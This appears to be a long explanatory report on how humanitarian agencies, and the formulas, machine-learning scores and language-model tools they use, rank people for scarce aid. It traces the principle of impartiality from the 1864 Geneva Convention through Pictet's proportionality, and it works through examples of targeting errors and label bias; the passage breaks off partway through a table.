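# How an AI Should Prioritize Scarce Humanitarian Aid and Remain Impartial

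## Scarce aid, who allocates it, and where AI is used

Humanitarian aid provides emergency food, cash, shelter, clean water, medical care and protection from violence to people caught in wars, disasters and epidemics. It is meant to save lives and relieve suffering now, whereas development aid pays for growth and public services over years. Most agencies that deliver humanitarian aid commit to impartiality, the principle of giving aid without adverse distinction and in order of need. The order matters most when there is too little aid for everyone, and the shortage has been severe since 2025.

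Somebody then has to decide who gets aid first. Aid workers and officials have long used lists, home visits and scoring sheets to do this. They now also use software, some of which learns its rules from data. How such software should rank people, and how to tell whether it does so impartially, are questions for both humanitarian ethics and the statistics of machine learning.

### Who pays and who delivers

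Humanitarian funding comes from governments and from private giving by foundations and individuals, the two sources that ALNAP's *Executive summary* (2025) counts. A few governments give so much that a budget decision by one of them can change the total noticeably. OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that humanitarian aid from members of its Development Assistance Committee, mostly rich donor countries, fell by 35.8% in real terms in 2025, to $15.5 billion. The United States cut its aid of all kinds by 56.9% that year and accounted for three-quarters of the decline in the committee's total aid.

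OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that humanitarian aid in 2026 will be 40.3%, or $9.3 billion, below its 2024 level. The projection is rough because it applies each donor's 2024 spending pattern to the donor's new total, so it misses any government that has since protected emergency aid or cut it more than its other aid. Knowledge4Policy's summary of the *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026) gives a wider count, which includes private money and donors outside the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, and shows a smaller fall of 20% in 2025, to the lowest level in a decade. Gulf states have risen in the donor rankings as others cut aid. Eastleigh Voice's *Global humanitarian aid falls to decade low as donor funding shrinks* lists the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as the fourth and fifth largest donors.

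UN agencies such as the World Food Programme (WFP) and the refugee agency UNHCR deliver much of the aid, alongside international charities, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and local organizations. Some of the money passes through pooled funds, which combine contributions from many donors for a single country. By the end of 2025, local and national partners had received 55% of the money these funds had allocated, a record share, according to *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian work. *Cash-strapped UN agencies receive lion's share of humanitarian pooled funds* (Usher, 2026) reports that after the US contributed $2 billion, the share going through UN agencies rose sharply and direct funding to local groups fell sharply. This shift matters for ranking because the organization that delivers aid is often the one that registers people, and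 people who aren't registered can't be ranked.

### How large the shortfall is

Each December OCHA publishes a Global Humanitarian Overview, which adds up the response plans for the world's crises. "People in need" are those its analysts judge to require assistance, and "people targeted" are those the plans aim to help. The table's 2025 column gives totals as of April 2026 (OCHA, 2026), except for the two rows on people put first, which date from October 2025. The needs, targets and requests for 2026 and 2027 are the figures at launch.

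| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in need | 307.1 million | 239 million | 234 million |
| People targeted | 184.8 million | 135 million | 148 million |
| Money asked for | $45.47 billion | $33 billion | $37 billion |
| People put first | 114 million | 87 million | – |
| Money asked for to help them | $29 billion | $23 billion | – |
| Money received | $15.98 billion (35.1%) | 45% or 71%, by differing accounts | – |
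| People reached | 97.8 million (country plans only) | 95 million | – |

The rows on people put first come from what the UN calls hyper-prioritization. In June 2025, as donors cut funding, OCHA reviewed plans it had already trimmed and identified the people whose lives were most immediately at risk. Tom Fletcher, the UN's emergency relief coordinator, described the exercise in OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025) as "the cruel math of doing less with less". The larger appeal stayed open, and at the end of October OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2025 Monthly Updates* (2025) still listed the full request of more than $45 billion, including the urgent $29 billion. OCHA built the same two tiers into the 2026 plan from the start and justified them by impartiality, which it interprets as a call to reach the people in most urgent distress first.

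OCHA narrowed its count of people in need, so the drop from 307 million to 239 million does not mean that 68 million people recovered. According to OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026*, the figure for Burkina Faso fell 25% from 2025 to 2026 mainly because analysts now include only areas with a severity rating of 3 or higher. A family in an area rated 2 is no longer counted, even if it is as hungry as before. The totals are therefore a poor guide to whether the world's needs are rising or falling, though they do show how far funding falls short of the plans.

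OCHA released the 2027 overview on 7 December 2026. It covers 41 countries through 29 response plans. A report from the UN's news service, carried by allAfrica (2026), attributes the higher request to rising needs and costs. It also says that 31 million people with severe needs received no aid in 2026.

It is less clear how much money came in for 2026. Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion as Ebola, El Niño* (2026) reports that the appeal was about 71% funded, while Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) puts it at 45%. The two outlets may be using different totals, since 45% of the full $33 billion is about $15 billion and 71% of the urgent $23 billion is about $16 billion. Neither outlet mentions the smaller total, so this is a guess. Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026) reports that by late November UNHCR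 had raised only $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it wanted for the year.

The number of people reached overstates the aid delivered, since it includes people who got only part of what they were due. In the Central African Republic, more than half of those who received assistance got a third of the expected amount, and Sudanese refugees arriving in Uganda got 60% of the standard food ration, according to OCHA's *Under fire and under pressure*. An agency that runs short can give everyone less or give fewer people a full share, and ranking people matters most in the second case.

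### Four levels of allocation

Before a sack of grain reaches a particular kitchen, people have made choices at several levels, and AI has a different part in each.

The highest level of allocation is the choice between crises. Donor governments make most of these decisions, and need is only one of their motives. In 2025, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in official aid of all kinds from the OECD committee's members and the EU institutions, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries combined, according to OECD figures. Much of the money for Ukraine was loans rather than emergency relief, so the comparison overstates the imbalance in humanitarian aid, but it shows how much strategic interests can influence budgets. Costs also differ between crises: funding requests in the 2027 plans average $250 per person targeted, but are about $1,500 per person in the Palestinian territories.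 AI has no established role at this level, and even a model that ranked households perfectly within one country could not change a donor's preference for another.

Agencies must then choose between areas within a crisis. This choice matters a great deal in Somalia, where aid groups working on food had to cut the number of people they assisted by 70%, according to OCHA. Analysts rate the severity of needs district by district, and forecasting tools help where information is thin. WFP's HungerMap Live, a public online map of hunger, covers many countries, including Somalia. It displays WFP's recent survey results where they exist. Elsewhere, a machine-learning model estimates the share of people in each area who are not eating enough, using data such as rainfall, vegetation, food prices and conflict. These estimates can help an agency decide where to send food or a survey team, but they describe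 whole areas and can't identify the hungriest household in a district. The model is also hardest to check where nobody has done a survey.

At the household level, the best-documented use of AI is in Togo. The government's Novissi programme used mobile-phone records to rank people for cash, with the aim of reaching the poorest 29%.

The last choice, which person to attend to first, falls to whoever staffs the registration desk, hotline or clinic. AI for this level is less mature. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a small model that uses households' intake answers to arrange cases into a queue for human review. By design, it cannot reject anyone. So far it has been trained only on a synthetic population whose preferences Nowak wrote in advance, so the design is interesting, but there is no evidence yet of how it would treat real applicants.

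*Targeting* means choosing who is eligible for aid, and *prioritization* means ordering the eligible people when aid cannot reach them all. In the UN plan for 2026, targeting narrowed the 239 million people in need to 135 million eligible for aid, and prioritization put 87 million of them first.

### Three kinds of tool

Three kinds of software rank households and individuals. A scoring formula adds up points for a few observable facts, each with a fixed weight. The most common one, the proxy means test, estimates how poor a household is from traits such as its housing and belongings. A machine-learned score comes from a model trained to find patterns in data, such as a link between how people use their phones and how much they consume. A language-model assistant, built on the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads case notes in ordinary prose and proposes a ranking, usually with reasons.

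Formulas, learned scores and language models differ in how easily an outsider can inspect them. Anyone can read a formula's weights and dispute them. A learned score may combine hundreds of signals, but it gives the same output for the same input, and a statistician can test it against a survey. A language model can consider circumstances that forms leave out, such as a neighbour who has stopped sharing her well, but its ranking may also depend on how a caseworker phrased the file.

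Villages still draw up their own lists of the poorest, and governments still choose whole districts and pay everyone in them, so Nowak overstates the case in arguing that with today's budgets prioritization on this scale "has no manual alternative". Nowak's doubt that human choice is a neutral baseline is better supported. People favour their own group, and a meta-analysis that Nowak cites puts the average effect at about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but matters when food is at stake. The useful comparison is between a given tool and the method an agency would otherwise use, and it requires a way to count mistakes.

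### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 households are in severe need. An agency has aid for 300 households and uses a formula, a model or a committee to pick them. A careful survey afterwards finds that 180 of the 300 chosen households were in severe need.

| | Aided | Not aided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In severe need | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not in severe need | 120 | 580 | 700 |
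| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of households in need that the method selects, here 180 of 300, or 60%. The *exclusion error* is the share it leaves out, 120 of 300, or 40%. *Precision* is the share of aided households that are in need, also 180 of 300, or 60%. The *inclusion error* is the share of aided households that are not in need, again 40%.

The two errors match here because the agency had as many places as there were households in need. The exclusion error is the share of households in need that the method misses, and the inclusion error is the share of places that go to households not in need. Each place given to a household outside the group leaves one household inside it without aid, so the two errors are the same fraction. Togo's programme shows the same equality. Nowak reports that precision and recall were both 47% in the rural evaluation. Picking names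 at random would have scored about 29% on both, the target group's share of the population. Using phone records therefore helped considerably, but more than half of the people the programme was for were still left out.

When money runs short, the inclusion error can fall while the exclusion error rises. If the agency in the town can afford only 200 places and 140 go to households in severe need, the inclusion error falls to 30% and the exclusion error rises to 53%. Even a perfect method would leave out 100 of the 300 households in severe need, so the budget accounts for that third and the method only for the rest of the exclusion error. Worldwide, humanitarians reached 95 million people in 2026 out of 239 million in need at the start of the year, an exclusion error of at least 60% even if everyone reached was in need.

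Published error rates are easy to misread because they reflect a scheme's budget as well as its targeting method. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, none of which had an exclusion error below 44%. A scheme with money for only half of its intended group would have an exclusion error of at least 50%, however well it chose recipients.

Both error rates also give every miss the same weight. The exclusion error would be 40% whether the 120 households that the agency overlooked were only just inside the line for severe need or were the 120 worst off in the town.

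## What impartiality requires

Impartiality requires an agency to ignore differences such as nationality and to prioritize people by how badly they need help. Error rates don't reflect differences in need, because they weight every missed household equally. The duty to ignore nationality entered the law in 1864, in a treaty about wounded soldiers. The duty to put the most urgent cases first entered humanitarian doctrine about ninety years later and was borrowed from army doctors.

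### Where the two clauses come from

In August 1864 a diplomatic conference in Geneva adopted the *Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded in Armies*. Its Article 6 obliged armies to collect and care for wounded and sick combatants, "to whatever nation they may belong". The article protected only soldiers, ruled out only distinctions of nationality, and set no order of treatment. Even this narrow rule was slow to spread beyond wars between states. In 1912 an international Red Cross conference refused to discuss aid to the victims of civil wars, after one delegate argued that insurgents were criminals. Jean Pictet describes this episode in his 1979 commentary on the Red Cross principles, of which he was the main architect. He was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that founded the movement.

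After the Second World War, governments widened the rule. Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention (I) for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949) forbids any adverse distinction (treating someone worse) based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinion or similar criteria. It also says that "only urgent medical reasons" can justify treating one patient before another. When wounded soldiers from both armies overwhelm a field hospital, its doctors must first treat those who would die if they had to wait, whichever side they fought for. This sorting is called triage, and armies had practised it since the early nineteenth century.

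Pictet extended the rule from the field hospital to relief of every kind. In a thesis published in 1955, he proposed that agencies divide the available help according to "the relative importance of individual needs and in their order of urgency". He called this proportionality and pointed to Article 12 as a precedent. He quotes John Kennedy of the British Red Cross, who wrote in 1946 that the Red Cross had only one rule, "the greatest help to the greatest need", and he developed that idea into a doctrine. When the Red Cross movement adopted its seven Fundamental Principles in Vienna in 1965, it merged his separate principles of non-discrimination and proportionality into one, impartiality.

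The phrase people now quote most often, "guided solely by their needs", comes from the statutes that the movement revised in 1986. The current wording appears in ICRC's *The Fundamental Principles of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement*. In the 1965 text, as Pictet prints it, the movement promises to relieve suffering, "giving priority to the most urgent cases of distress", but there is no clause about acting on need alone. Pictet thought the sentence was badly drafted and wanted it to mention help in proportion to suffering.

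Other humanitarian organizations took up the principle in the 1990s. In resolution 46/182 of 1991, the UN General Assembly required humanitarian assistance to follow the principles of humanity, neutrality and impartiality. The Assembly endorsed independence in a later resolution, and OCHA's *Humanitarian Principles* (2023) traces all four to the Red Cross. In 1994 the Red Cross and several relief charities drafted a Code of Conduct for disaster relief. It includes both halves of impartiality, promising aid "without adverse distinction of any kind" and stating that priorities are "calculated on the basis of need alone".

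*It's all relative*, an article on the legal status of the humanitarian principles, argues that they have no fixed content in law, because the duties of a state, a UN agency or a charity depend on which text binds it. An agency that buys ranking software therefore can't give the programmers a universal legal definition of impartiality. But it can rely on the two clauses, which appear in both the Red Cross principles and the Code of Conduct with only small differences in wording.

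### Neutrality, independence and equal shares

Neutrality means taking no side in a war or a political controversy. Independence means keeping enough autonomy from governments to act on the principles. The ICRC treats humanity and impartiality as goals, and neutrality and independence as tools that help aid workers win trust and gain access. In Pictet's account, a neutral person refuses to judge, while an impartial person judges by rules fixed in advance.

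An organization can be neutral or impartial without being both. An agency that sends identical convoys to both sides of a front line may be neutral, but it isn't impartial if hunger is far worse on one side. A government at war is not neutral, yet its doctors must still treat wounded enemies in order of medical urgency.

Pictet also complained that the 1965 conference had used the wrong word, because he thought impartiality was strictly a quality of the person who hands out the aid. A charity that withholds help from a racial group discriminates, whereas a relief worker who slips extra rations to a friend is partial. Current accounts usually keep the duty to avoid personal favoritism as a third element of the principle. A ranking program has no personal ties, so this duty falls on the people who write its rules and those who can override its output.

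Impartiality does not require equal shares. Pictet imagines someone with two pieces of bread who meets two travellers, one who has just eaten and one who has had nothing all day. Giving each a piece would be equal but silly. His rule is to help people in proportion to their suffering, with allowance for urgency. This covers both how much each person gets and who gets it first. The greatest need usually comes first, but a small, urgent one, such as a child's dose of rehydration salts, may have to come before a large one that can wait, such as a new roof.

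He concedes that equal shares are sometimes the best anyone can do. A passer-by in a hurry gives two beggars the same amount. With more time, he notices that one is old and the other has lost an arm, and then learns that the old man is alone and the younger one has children to feed. Each fact changes what seems fair, so on this view equal division is reasonable when the giver knows little about the recipients, and less so as he learns more.

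Dividing aid can also make it useless. If curing a patient takes a full dose of serum, splitting one dose between two patients will cure neither. Pictet concludes that it is often better to help a limited group properly than to spread supplies so thinly that nobody gets enough. People an agency ranks low may then get nothing.

### Whether the clauses conflict

In *The invention of impartiality*, the historian Joël Glasman argues that the two clauses contradict each other. The first treats all people as equal and prohibits discrimination between them. The second brings discrimination back, because an agency has to differentiate between people to help them. The first clause lists some illegitimate grounds for discrimination, such as race and creed, but the second gives only a general formula for legitimate ones, with no examples.

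Glasman then considers how Pictet's formula of proportionality served the ICRC. The ICRC was in trouble by the early 1950s because critics had attacked its conduct during the war and the national Red Cross societies had published seventeen principles of their own in 1946, which threatened its position as guardian of the doctrine. Proportionality let the ICRC, a committee in Geneva with no ties to any of the victims, present itself as the only body able to give according to need alone, since national societies favour compatriots and churches favour fellow believers.

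Glasman's third argument is that agencies can calculate priorities by need only if they can calculate suffering. In his account, humanitarians resembled judges or clinicians in the nineteenth century but now resemble scientists, and moral authority has passed to whoever controls the indicators. He also distrusts the rule's origin in military triage, which served to preserve an army's fighting strength as well as to save lives, and so could favour the soldier who would soon be fit to return to the front over the one who was suffering most.

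Pictet had already answered the charge of contradiction. He reads the Geneva Conventions' ban on *adverse* distinctions as leaving room for distinctions based on need, which he calls "proper and even obligatory" for the Red Cross. People have equal rights but unequal needs, so treating them as equals can mean giving them different amounts of aid. Suppose a hospital orders its patients only by the severity of their wounds. Two soldiers from opposing armies with identical wounds get the same place in the queue, and a third man who is bleeding to death goes ahead of both. The hospital makes no adverse distinction and still treats the most urgent case first, so the two clauses can't be contradictory.

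The reply is logically sound, but it assumes that someone can tell which traits bear on need, which is often hard. The 1949 Convention itself requires special consideration for women, and Pictet thinks it proper to give warmer clothing or quarters to captives used to a tropical climate. Origin is normally a forbidden ground for distinction, but here it is evidence of a real need. The same trait can matter in one place and not in another. Marc DuBois, a humanitarian consultant, sensibly suggests in *Impartiality* (2024) that identity can guide where aid workers look first but should not settle who gets help. He warns that agencies otherwise serve groups that are vulnerable in general and miss the people who are worst off in the crisis at hand. One of his examples is older people in Ukraine.

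Glasman's points about origins are weaker. Article 12 allows only urgent medical reasons for treating one patient before another, so a doctor who treats the lightly wounded first because they can soon fight again violates it. The drafters adopted the method of triage without its military purpose. The ICRC's self-interest does not show that the principle is wrong, since a rule can benefit its author and still be fair. But that self-interest is a good reason to ask who gains authority when an agency adopts a particular way of scoring need. The same question applies to a company that sells the scoring software.

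I also would not fully accept his argument about calculation, because ranking people requires comparing them, and a nurse can compare two patients without assigning a number to either.

 

Comparing needs becomes harder with scale and distance. DuBois points out that staff can find the neediest person in a clinic's waiting room far more easily than across a country, and that nobody has a common measure for cholera deaths in Zimbabwe, sexual violence in Myanmar and ruined infrastructure in Ukraine. Pictet conceded in 1955, in a passage that Glasman quotes, that applying proportionality fully would require omniscience. Software makes the problem worse because a program can compare only what somebody has recorded. Glasman is therefore wrong that the clauses conflict, but right that "need alone" gives great power to whoever defines and measures need.

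Pictet's own exceptions are harder to reconcile with the principle. Where there is medicine for only some of the patients, he would let a doctor favour people with family responsibilities, the young over the old or women over men, or leave the choice to chance. Drawing lots between people in equal need is consistent with both clauses. The other preferences are consistent only where they reflect a difference in need, and elsewhere in the same commentary he insists that legitimate distinctions rest on need and weakness alone. He was describing one person's agonized decision at a bedside. A program would apply the same preference to every case it handled, which turns a forgivable choice into a policy of discrimination. (Whether a patient's chance of survival may count is a separate question, which belongs with the definition of need.)

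### People who receive nothing

DuBois argues that impartiality directs agencies to the people most in need, not just to people with some needs. Those most in need may be people no aid worker has met, so judging a distribution by the people in the queue misses much of what the principle demands. Many agencies take care not to discriminate among the people they serve but neglect proportionality, which means giving aid in proportion to need. They do so partly because accessible places are easier to work in and partly because large numbers of recipients look good in reports. In South Sudan, he writes, aid clustered around sites set up to protect civilians, while people in more desperate situations outside those sites got less.

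An aid programme can give every family at a site the right ration in the right order and still fail people who are not on the distribution list. A reviewer who checks only that list will not find the problem. DuBois also warns that unless an agency distributes aid impartially and explains how it chose recipients, those left out may conclude that the aid went to people with connections.

This reading is demanding, and DuBois does not expect agencies to meet it perfectly. He doubts that any organization is even 90% impartial, and he would rather agencies made compromises openly than claimed full compliance. That seems right, provided an agency records who loses out from each compromise. Otherwise, it could justify almost any choice of a convenient location as a "principled compromise".

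### Four cases

Pictet illustrates non-discrimination with a story from the end of the Second World War. Soldiers retaking their own country reached a small town with a number of wounded men. The woman in charge of the hospital told their commander that it was already full of enemy wounded. He ordered her to put them out. "Over my dead body", she replied, and he moved on. Pictet later uses the same story to discuss priority. He supposes that everyone in the hospital was seriously hurt. Had some been only lightly wounded, he says, the right course would have been to keep the worst cases from both armies and send the others to the next town. Impartiality therefore rules out both evicting a man because he is an enemy and keeping a lightly wounded enemy in bed while a dying compatriot waits outside.

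Suppose 50 households in a village each need four sacks of grain to last until the harvest. Twenty have none and thirty have two sacks each. An agency brings 100 sacks, and the village elders insist on equal shares of two sacks per household. The thirty would then have all they need, and the twenty would have half. If the agency instead gave 3.2 sacks to each of the twenty and 1.2 to each of the thirty, every household would have 3.2 sacks, or 80% of what it needs.

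On these figures, equal division makes no adverse distinction but fails to give priority to need. The elders still have a serious argument that singling out individuals for aid can shame recipients, strain the ties that help a village survive, and set neighbours against one another. One could go further and argue that outsiders shouldn't impose an individual idea of fairness on people who share a communal one. That argument is strongest when the poorest households themselves accept equal shares, and much weaker when the elders speak for them. An agency has good reason to agree to equal shares if needs are roughly alike, if it can't tell whose needs are greater, or if targeting would expose the poorest to retaliation. Without such a reason, agreeing would let better-off households decide how hungry the poorest go.

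DuBois describes an agency that knows people in Region X are worst off but lacks the security expertise to work there, so it helps people in the safer Region Y instead. He accepts this as a compromise, since leaving supplies in a warehouse would help nobody. But the agency still owes something to Region X, and he thinks it should make building the missing capacity an institutional goal. Impartiality can also help an agency gain access. *Translating impartiality into operations from a financial perspective* (Wang and Fang, 2024) explains that humanitarian law requires the parties to a conflict to let impartial relief through to civilians in need. An agency that drops Region X from its records weakens its case for access, and any ranking it then makes will wrongly show the people of Region Y as the neediest.

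The donors' own code rules out, in principle, earmarking money for one nationality. *Principles and good practice of humanitarian donorship* defines impartiality as action solely on the basis of need, with no discrimination between or within affected populations. In practice, agencies have long taken such money. During the Second World War, the ICRC delivered vast numbers of parcels that countries had sent to their own captured soldiers, while prisoners from countries unable to send any got nothing. The ICRC accepted the task because at least some prisoners would get help. It also asked donors to let it divert parcels to those in greater need. They occasionally agreed, though Pictet admits that this affected only a small part of the total.

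An agency can accept aid reserved for one nationality and remain impartial if it has enough unrestricted aid to make up the difference. Suppose there are two groups of refugees, 100 people of each nationality, all in equal need. The agency has 100 aid packages that it can give to anyone, and a donor offers 50 more for the first nationality only. By giving 25 of the unrestricted packages to the first group and 75 to the second, the agency can help 75 people in each, so the combined distribution is equal despite the donor's discrimination. If the donor instead offers 100 packages and the agency has only 20 of its own, 100 people in the first group get help and at most 20 in the second. Refusing the gift would make the outcome more equal only by leaving more people without aid. It is better to accept it, give all the unrestricted aid to the second group, and publish the imbalance so that the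 donor has to answer for it.

### Three checks

An auditor can apply the principle to a ranking as three checks. These are this report's own restatement of the principle, and no treaty or code sets them out in this form.

- **Non-discrimination check:** changing only a trait that has no bearing on need must not change a person's rank.
- **Priority check:** a person in greater need must never rank below a person in lesser need.
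- **Coverage check:** everyone affected must be among the people being ranked.

The first check comes from the rule of 1864 and the second from Pictet's proportionality. The third makes explicit DuBois's view that impartiality protects people whom an agency has not reached.

A ranking can pass any two of these checks and fail the third. A lottery among everyone affected ignores nationality and leaves nobody out, but it can put a starving family behind a comfortable one. A list that follows need and breaks every tie in favour of citizens passes the priority check, but it always puts a foreigner behind a citizen with the same need. A ranking of Region Y can order people there by need and without discrimination but still omit Region X, just as OCHA's narrower count for Burkina Faso omits hungry families in areas with a low severity rating. The coverage check doesn't require a file on every person.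 Where an agency has no names, it can enter an estimate of how many people are missing from the list and how severe their needs probably are, so that whoever decides where to send the next convoy can see the gap.

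## What counts as need, and whether expected benefit may count too

An auditor can't check that a ranking puts greater need first until someone has defined need. Aid workers use the word for at least five different things, and which of two households ranks higher can depend on which meaning is used.

### Five meanings of need

*Low consumption* describes a household's usual standard of living, measured as the daily value per person of what it eats, uses and buys. *Hunger now* covers only the last few days. Agencies ask which foods a household has eaten in the past week and how often it skipped meals or borrowed food. Nowak lists the Food Consumption Score and the reduced Coping Strategies Index among the standard measures. *Loss* is the gap between what a household had before a shock, such as a flood, and what it has afterwards. *Risk of future harm* is what will probably happen to the household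 without help. *Urgency* is how soon help must arrive to prevent that harm.

Suppose a flood hits a town where Amina and Bashir each head a household of five.

| Meaning of need | Amina's household | Bashir's household | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low consumption | $1.20 per person a day over the past year | $2.50 per person a day | Amina |
| Hunger now | Ate every day this week | Skipped meals on four days | Bashir |
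| Loss | None | Shop and stock destroyed | Bashir |
| Risk of future harm | Grain will run out three months before the harvest | A brother abroad will send money in two weeks | Amina |
| Urgency | Nobody is ill | A child needs treatment for severe diarrhoea today | Bashir |

More data would not settle who should come first, because the facts are not in dispute. The order depends partly on what kind of aid the agency can offer. A clinic should treat Bashir's child today. A programme that pays a monthly sum for two years should give more weight to Amina's long poverty and dwindling grain, since Bashir will probably have recovered well before the payments end. An agency that offers both kinds of aid therefore needs a separate list for each, because a single list would rank people wrongly for one of them.

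Loss alone is a poor measure of need. A merchant who has lost three-quarters of a fortune may still live better than Amina ever has, and impartial aid is meant to relieve people's suffering, not to restore their former positions. Hugo Slim, who writes on humanitarian ethics, makes a similar distinction in GPPi's *Painful Choices* (2024), an essay on how to set priorities as climate disasters multiply. Poorer Londoners may suffer more in a heatwave than richer ones, but if they can still meet their basic needs, Slim does not count the disparity as humanitarian need.

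He is more willing than most to count future distress. He argues that if distress will be worst in ten years, the risk to those future lives is already urgent, and he defends agencies whose staff drive past people in distress on their way to plant trees or build cisterns. He concedes that this stretches impartiality and may breach it. Amina's case is easier than his because she can predict roughly when her grain will run out, and helping her before then spares people who already exist from a hunger that is nearly certain. A mangrove swamp may save more lives over a decade, but nobody knows whose or how many, so a family starving today has a strong objection if the swamp is put first.

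Targeting methods also differ in the kind of need they find best. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) cites a comparison of two methods in Niger. The proxy means test was better at finding households that are always poor, so it would tend to favour Amina. Household economy analysis, which studies how families get their food and income, was better at finding those that are temporarily short of food, so it would tend to favour Bashir.

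### How a proxy means test works

A proxy means test treats need as low consumption. Officials in poor countries rely on it because few people there have payslips to prove their income. *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that campaigns on the Bank's policies, reports that the method began in Chile around 1980 and that at least 60 countries now use it. *Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) describes how officials build such a test.

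Programme designers start with a national survey that records in detail what a sample of households consumes, along with traits such as the number of children, the schooling of the household head, the material of the roof, and whether the family owns a radio or land. A statistician then runs a regression, which finds the weights for these traits that bring predicted consumption as close as possible to surveyed consumption. Interviewers visit many more households with a short scorecard that covers only the traits chosen for the formula. A computer applies the weights to predict each household's consumption, and the programme enrols every household below a cut-off, or enrols those with the lowest predictions until the places run out.

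The formula below uses invented weights. Statisticians usually predict the logarithm of consumption, because a dollar matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, and the logarithm turns equal percentage differences into equal steps.

Predicted log consumption = 0.60 + 0.25 if the roof is metal + 0.20 if the head finished primary school + 0.15 if the household has a phone − 0.08 for each child

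A family with a thatched roof, a phone, three children and a head who never went to school scores 0.51 on the scorecard, which converts to $1.67 per person a day. A widow who finished primary school and has a metal roof, a phone and four children scores 0.88, or $2.41. If the cut-off is $2.00, the family gets aid and the widow doesn't. But the scorecard doesn't account for the death of her husband, who put up the roof, and she and the children now live on $1.30 per person a day.

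Cases like hers are not unusual. R-squared measures the share of the variation in consumption between households that a formula explains. Kidd and Athias put it at 40 to 60% for most proxy means tests, so around half of the variation remains unexplained. Suppose that R-squared is 50%, that log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6, and that the formula's errors follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of the errors is then 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. On these assumptions, the formula is right on average for households with the widow's score and for those with the family's score, but a third of the first group really live on less than $2.00 a day and a third of the second live on more.

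Real data give similar results. Kidd and Athias applied a formula with an R-squared of 50% to Uganda's 2016–17 household survey. The fifth of households with the lowest predicted consumption included only 51% of the households that were actually in the poorest fifth. This design error would occur even if interviewers filled in every scorecard perfectly.

Interviewers make mistakes. In Indonesia, a check in 2011 found wrong entries in almost 15% of the data cells. Surveys also miss many families entirely. Pakistan's reached 85% of households and Indonesia's only 40%, so many families were excluded before anyone calculated a score. People also learn which answers make them look poor. And because surveys are expensive, governments put off repeating them. By 2020, Pakistan had not run a new one since 2009. A flood like the one that ruined Bashir would not have changed his score for years.

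Many formulas also include a household's region, because it improves the average prediction. Two families who are otherwise alike then get different scores because one has richer neighbours. Kidd and Athias think this is unfair to the very poor in better-off areas, and it's a hard case for the non-discrimination check. Region does carry information about need, but it describes the neighbours' need, and the family in the richer region loses out whenever its own circumstances differ from theirs. Studies of proxy means tests also record resentment when similar households are treated differently because of a score they can't understand, a concern that IMF (2017) notes in a summary of research on African countries. The same research found that in most cases the test could at least halve the inclusion error, so the formulas do keep many better-off households out.

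Machine learning can make the predictions more accurate. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray trained models on about 1.5 million records from Indonesia's household survey to identify the poorest 40% of the population by spending per person. A standard model missed 28% of poor households. Training separate models for clusters of neighbouring districts and adding data on each district's neighbours reduced this to 20%. However, the poorest 40% are much easier to identify than the poorest tenth. Both models also predict spending, so neither would identify a family that spends a fair amount but is hungry this week.

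### When a model predicts the wrong thing

The quantity a model learns to predict is called its *label*. In Indonesia the label was spending per person. A label stands in for need because nobody can measure need directly. If the label tracks need poorly, a model can predict it almost perfectly and still rank people wrongly.

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital with their medical records. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It scored patients by the predicted cost of their future care, which is usually higher for sicker people. But American hospitals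 and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

The predictions of spending were accurate for both groups, so testing their accuracy would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers simulated a fair selection by illness, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 18% to 47%. Deleting race from the inputs had not helped, but the researchers and the manufacturer cut the bias by 84% by having the model predict a combination of health and spending.

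An aid agency could easily repeat the mistake. If it trains a model on who received food last year, the model will learn which villages had a passable road. If it uses clinic visits as a label for illness, people who live too far away to visit will look healthy. Even consumption per person, a much better label, is calculated by dividing a household's total equally among its members, so a daughter-in-law who eats last is recorded as consuming as much as the men who eat first.

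Missing data can do similar damage. Nowak compared a model's ranking of households with their food consumption scores in four public surveys. In three of them, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.80 (1 would be perfect agreement). The fourth survey had not recorded income, so every household's income was an estimate, and the correlation was only 0.29. Even the higher correlations overstate the model's accuracy, because the food score was one of its inputs.

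### How many people targeting misses

Nowak cites a review of 42 schemes by Kidd and Athias. They used household surveys that recorded who actually received money, so their figures include both design errors and mistakes made in the field. Four of the schemes were universal, and each missed less than 10% of the people it was meant for, so Nowak is wrong to say that none of the 42 had an exclusion error below 44%. That figure is the lowest among the programmes and registries that cover a quarter or less of the relevant population. It belongs to Brazil's Bolsa Família, which checks declared incomes and does not use a proxy means test.

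The 19 schemes that used proxy means tests had an average exclusion error of 60%. Kidd and Athias matched the size of the intended group to each scheme's coverage, so if a scheme reaches 10% of households, its intended recipients are the poorest 10%. A perfect method would therefore have no exclusion error, however small the budget. A lottery with 10% coverage would reach only 10% of the intended recipients, so its exclusion error would be 90%. The table compares the errors that Kidd and Athias found with this lottery benchmark, which is 100% minus coverage.

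| Scheme | Coverage | Error of a lottery | Actual exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, Asignaciones Familiares | 45% | 55% | 29% |
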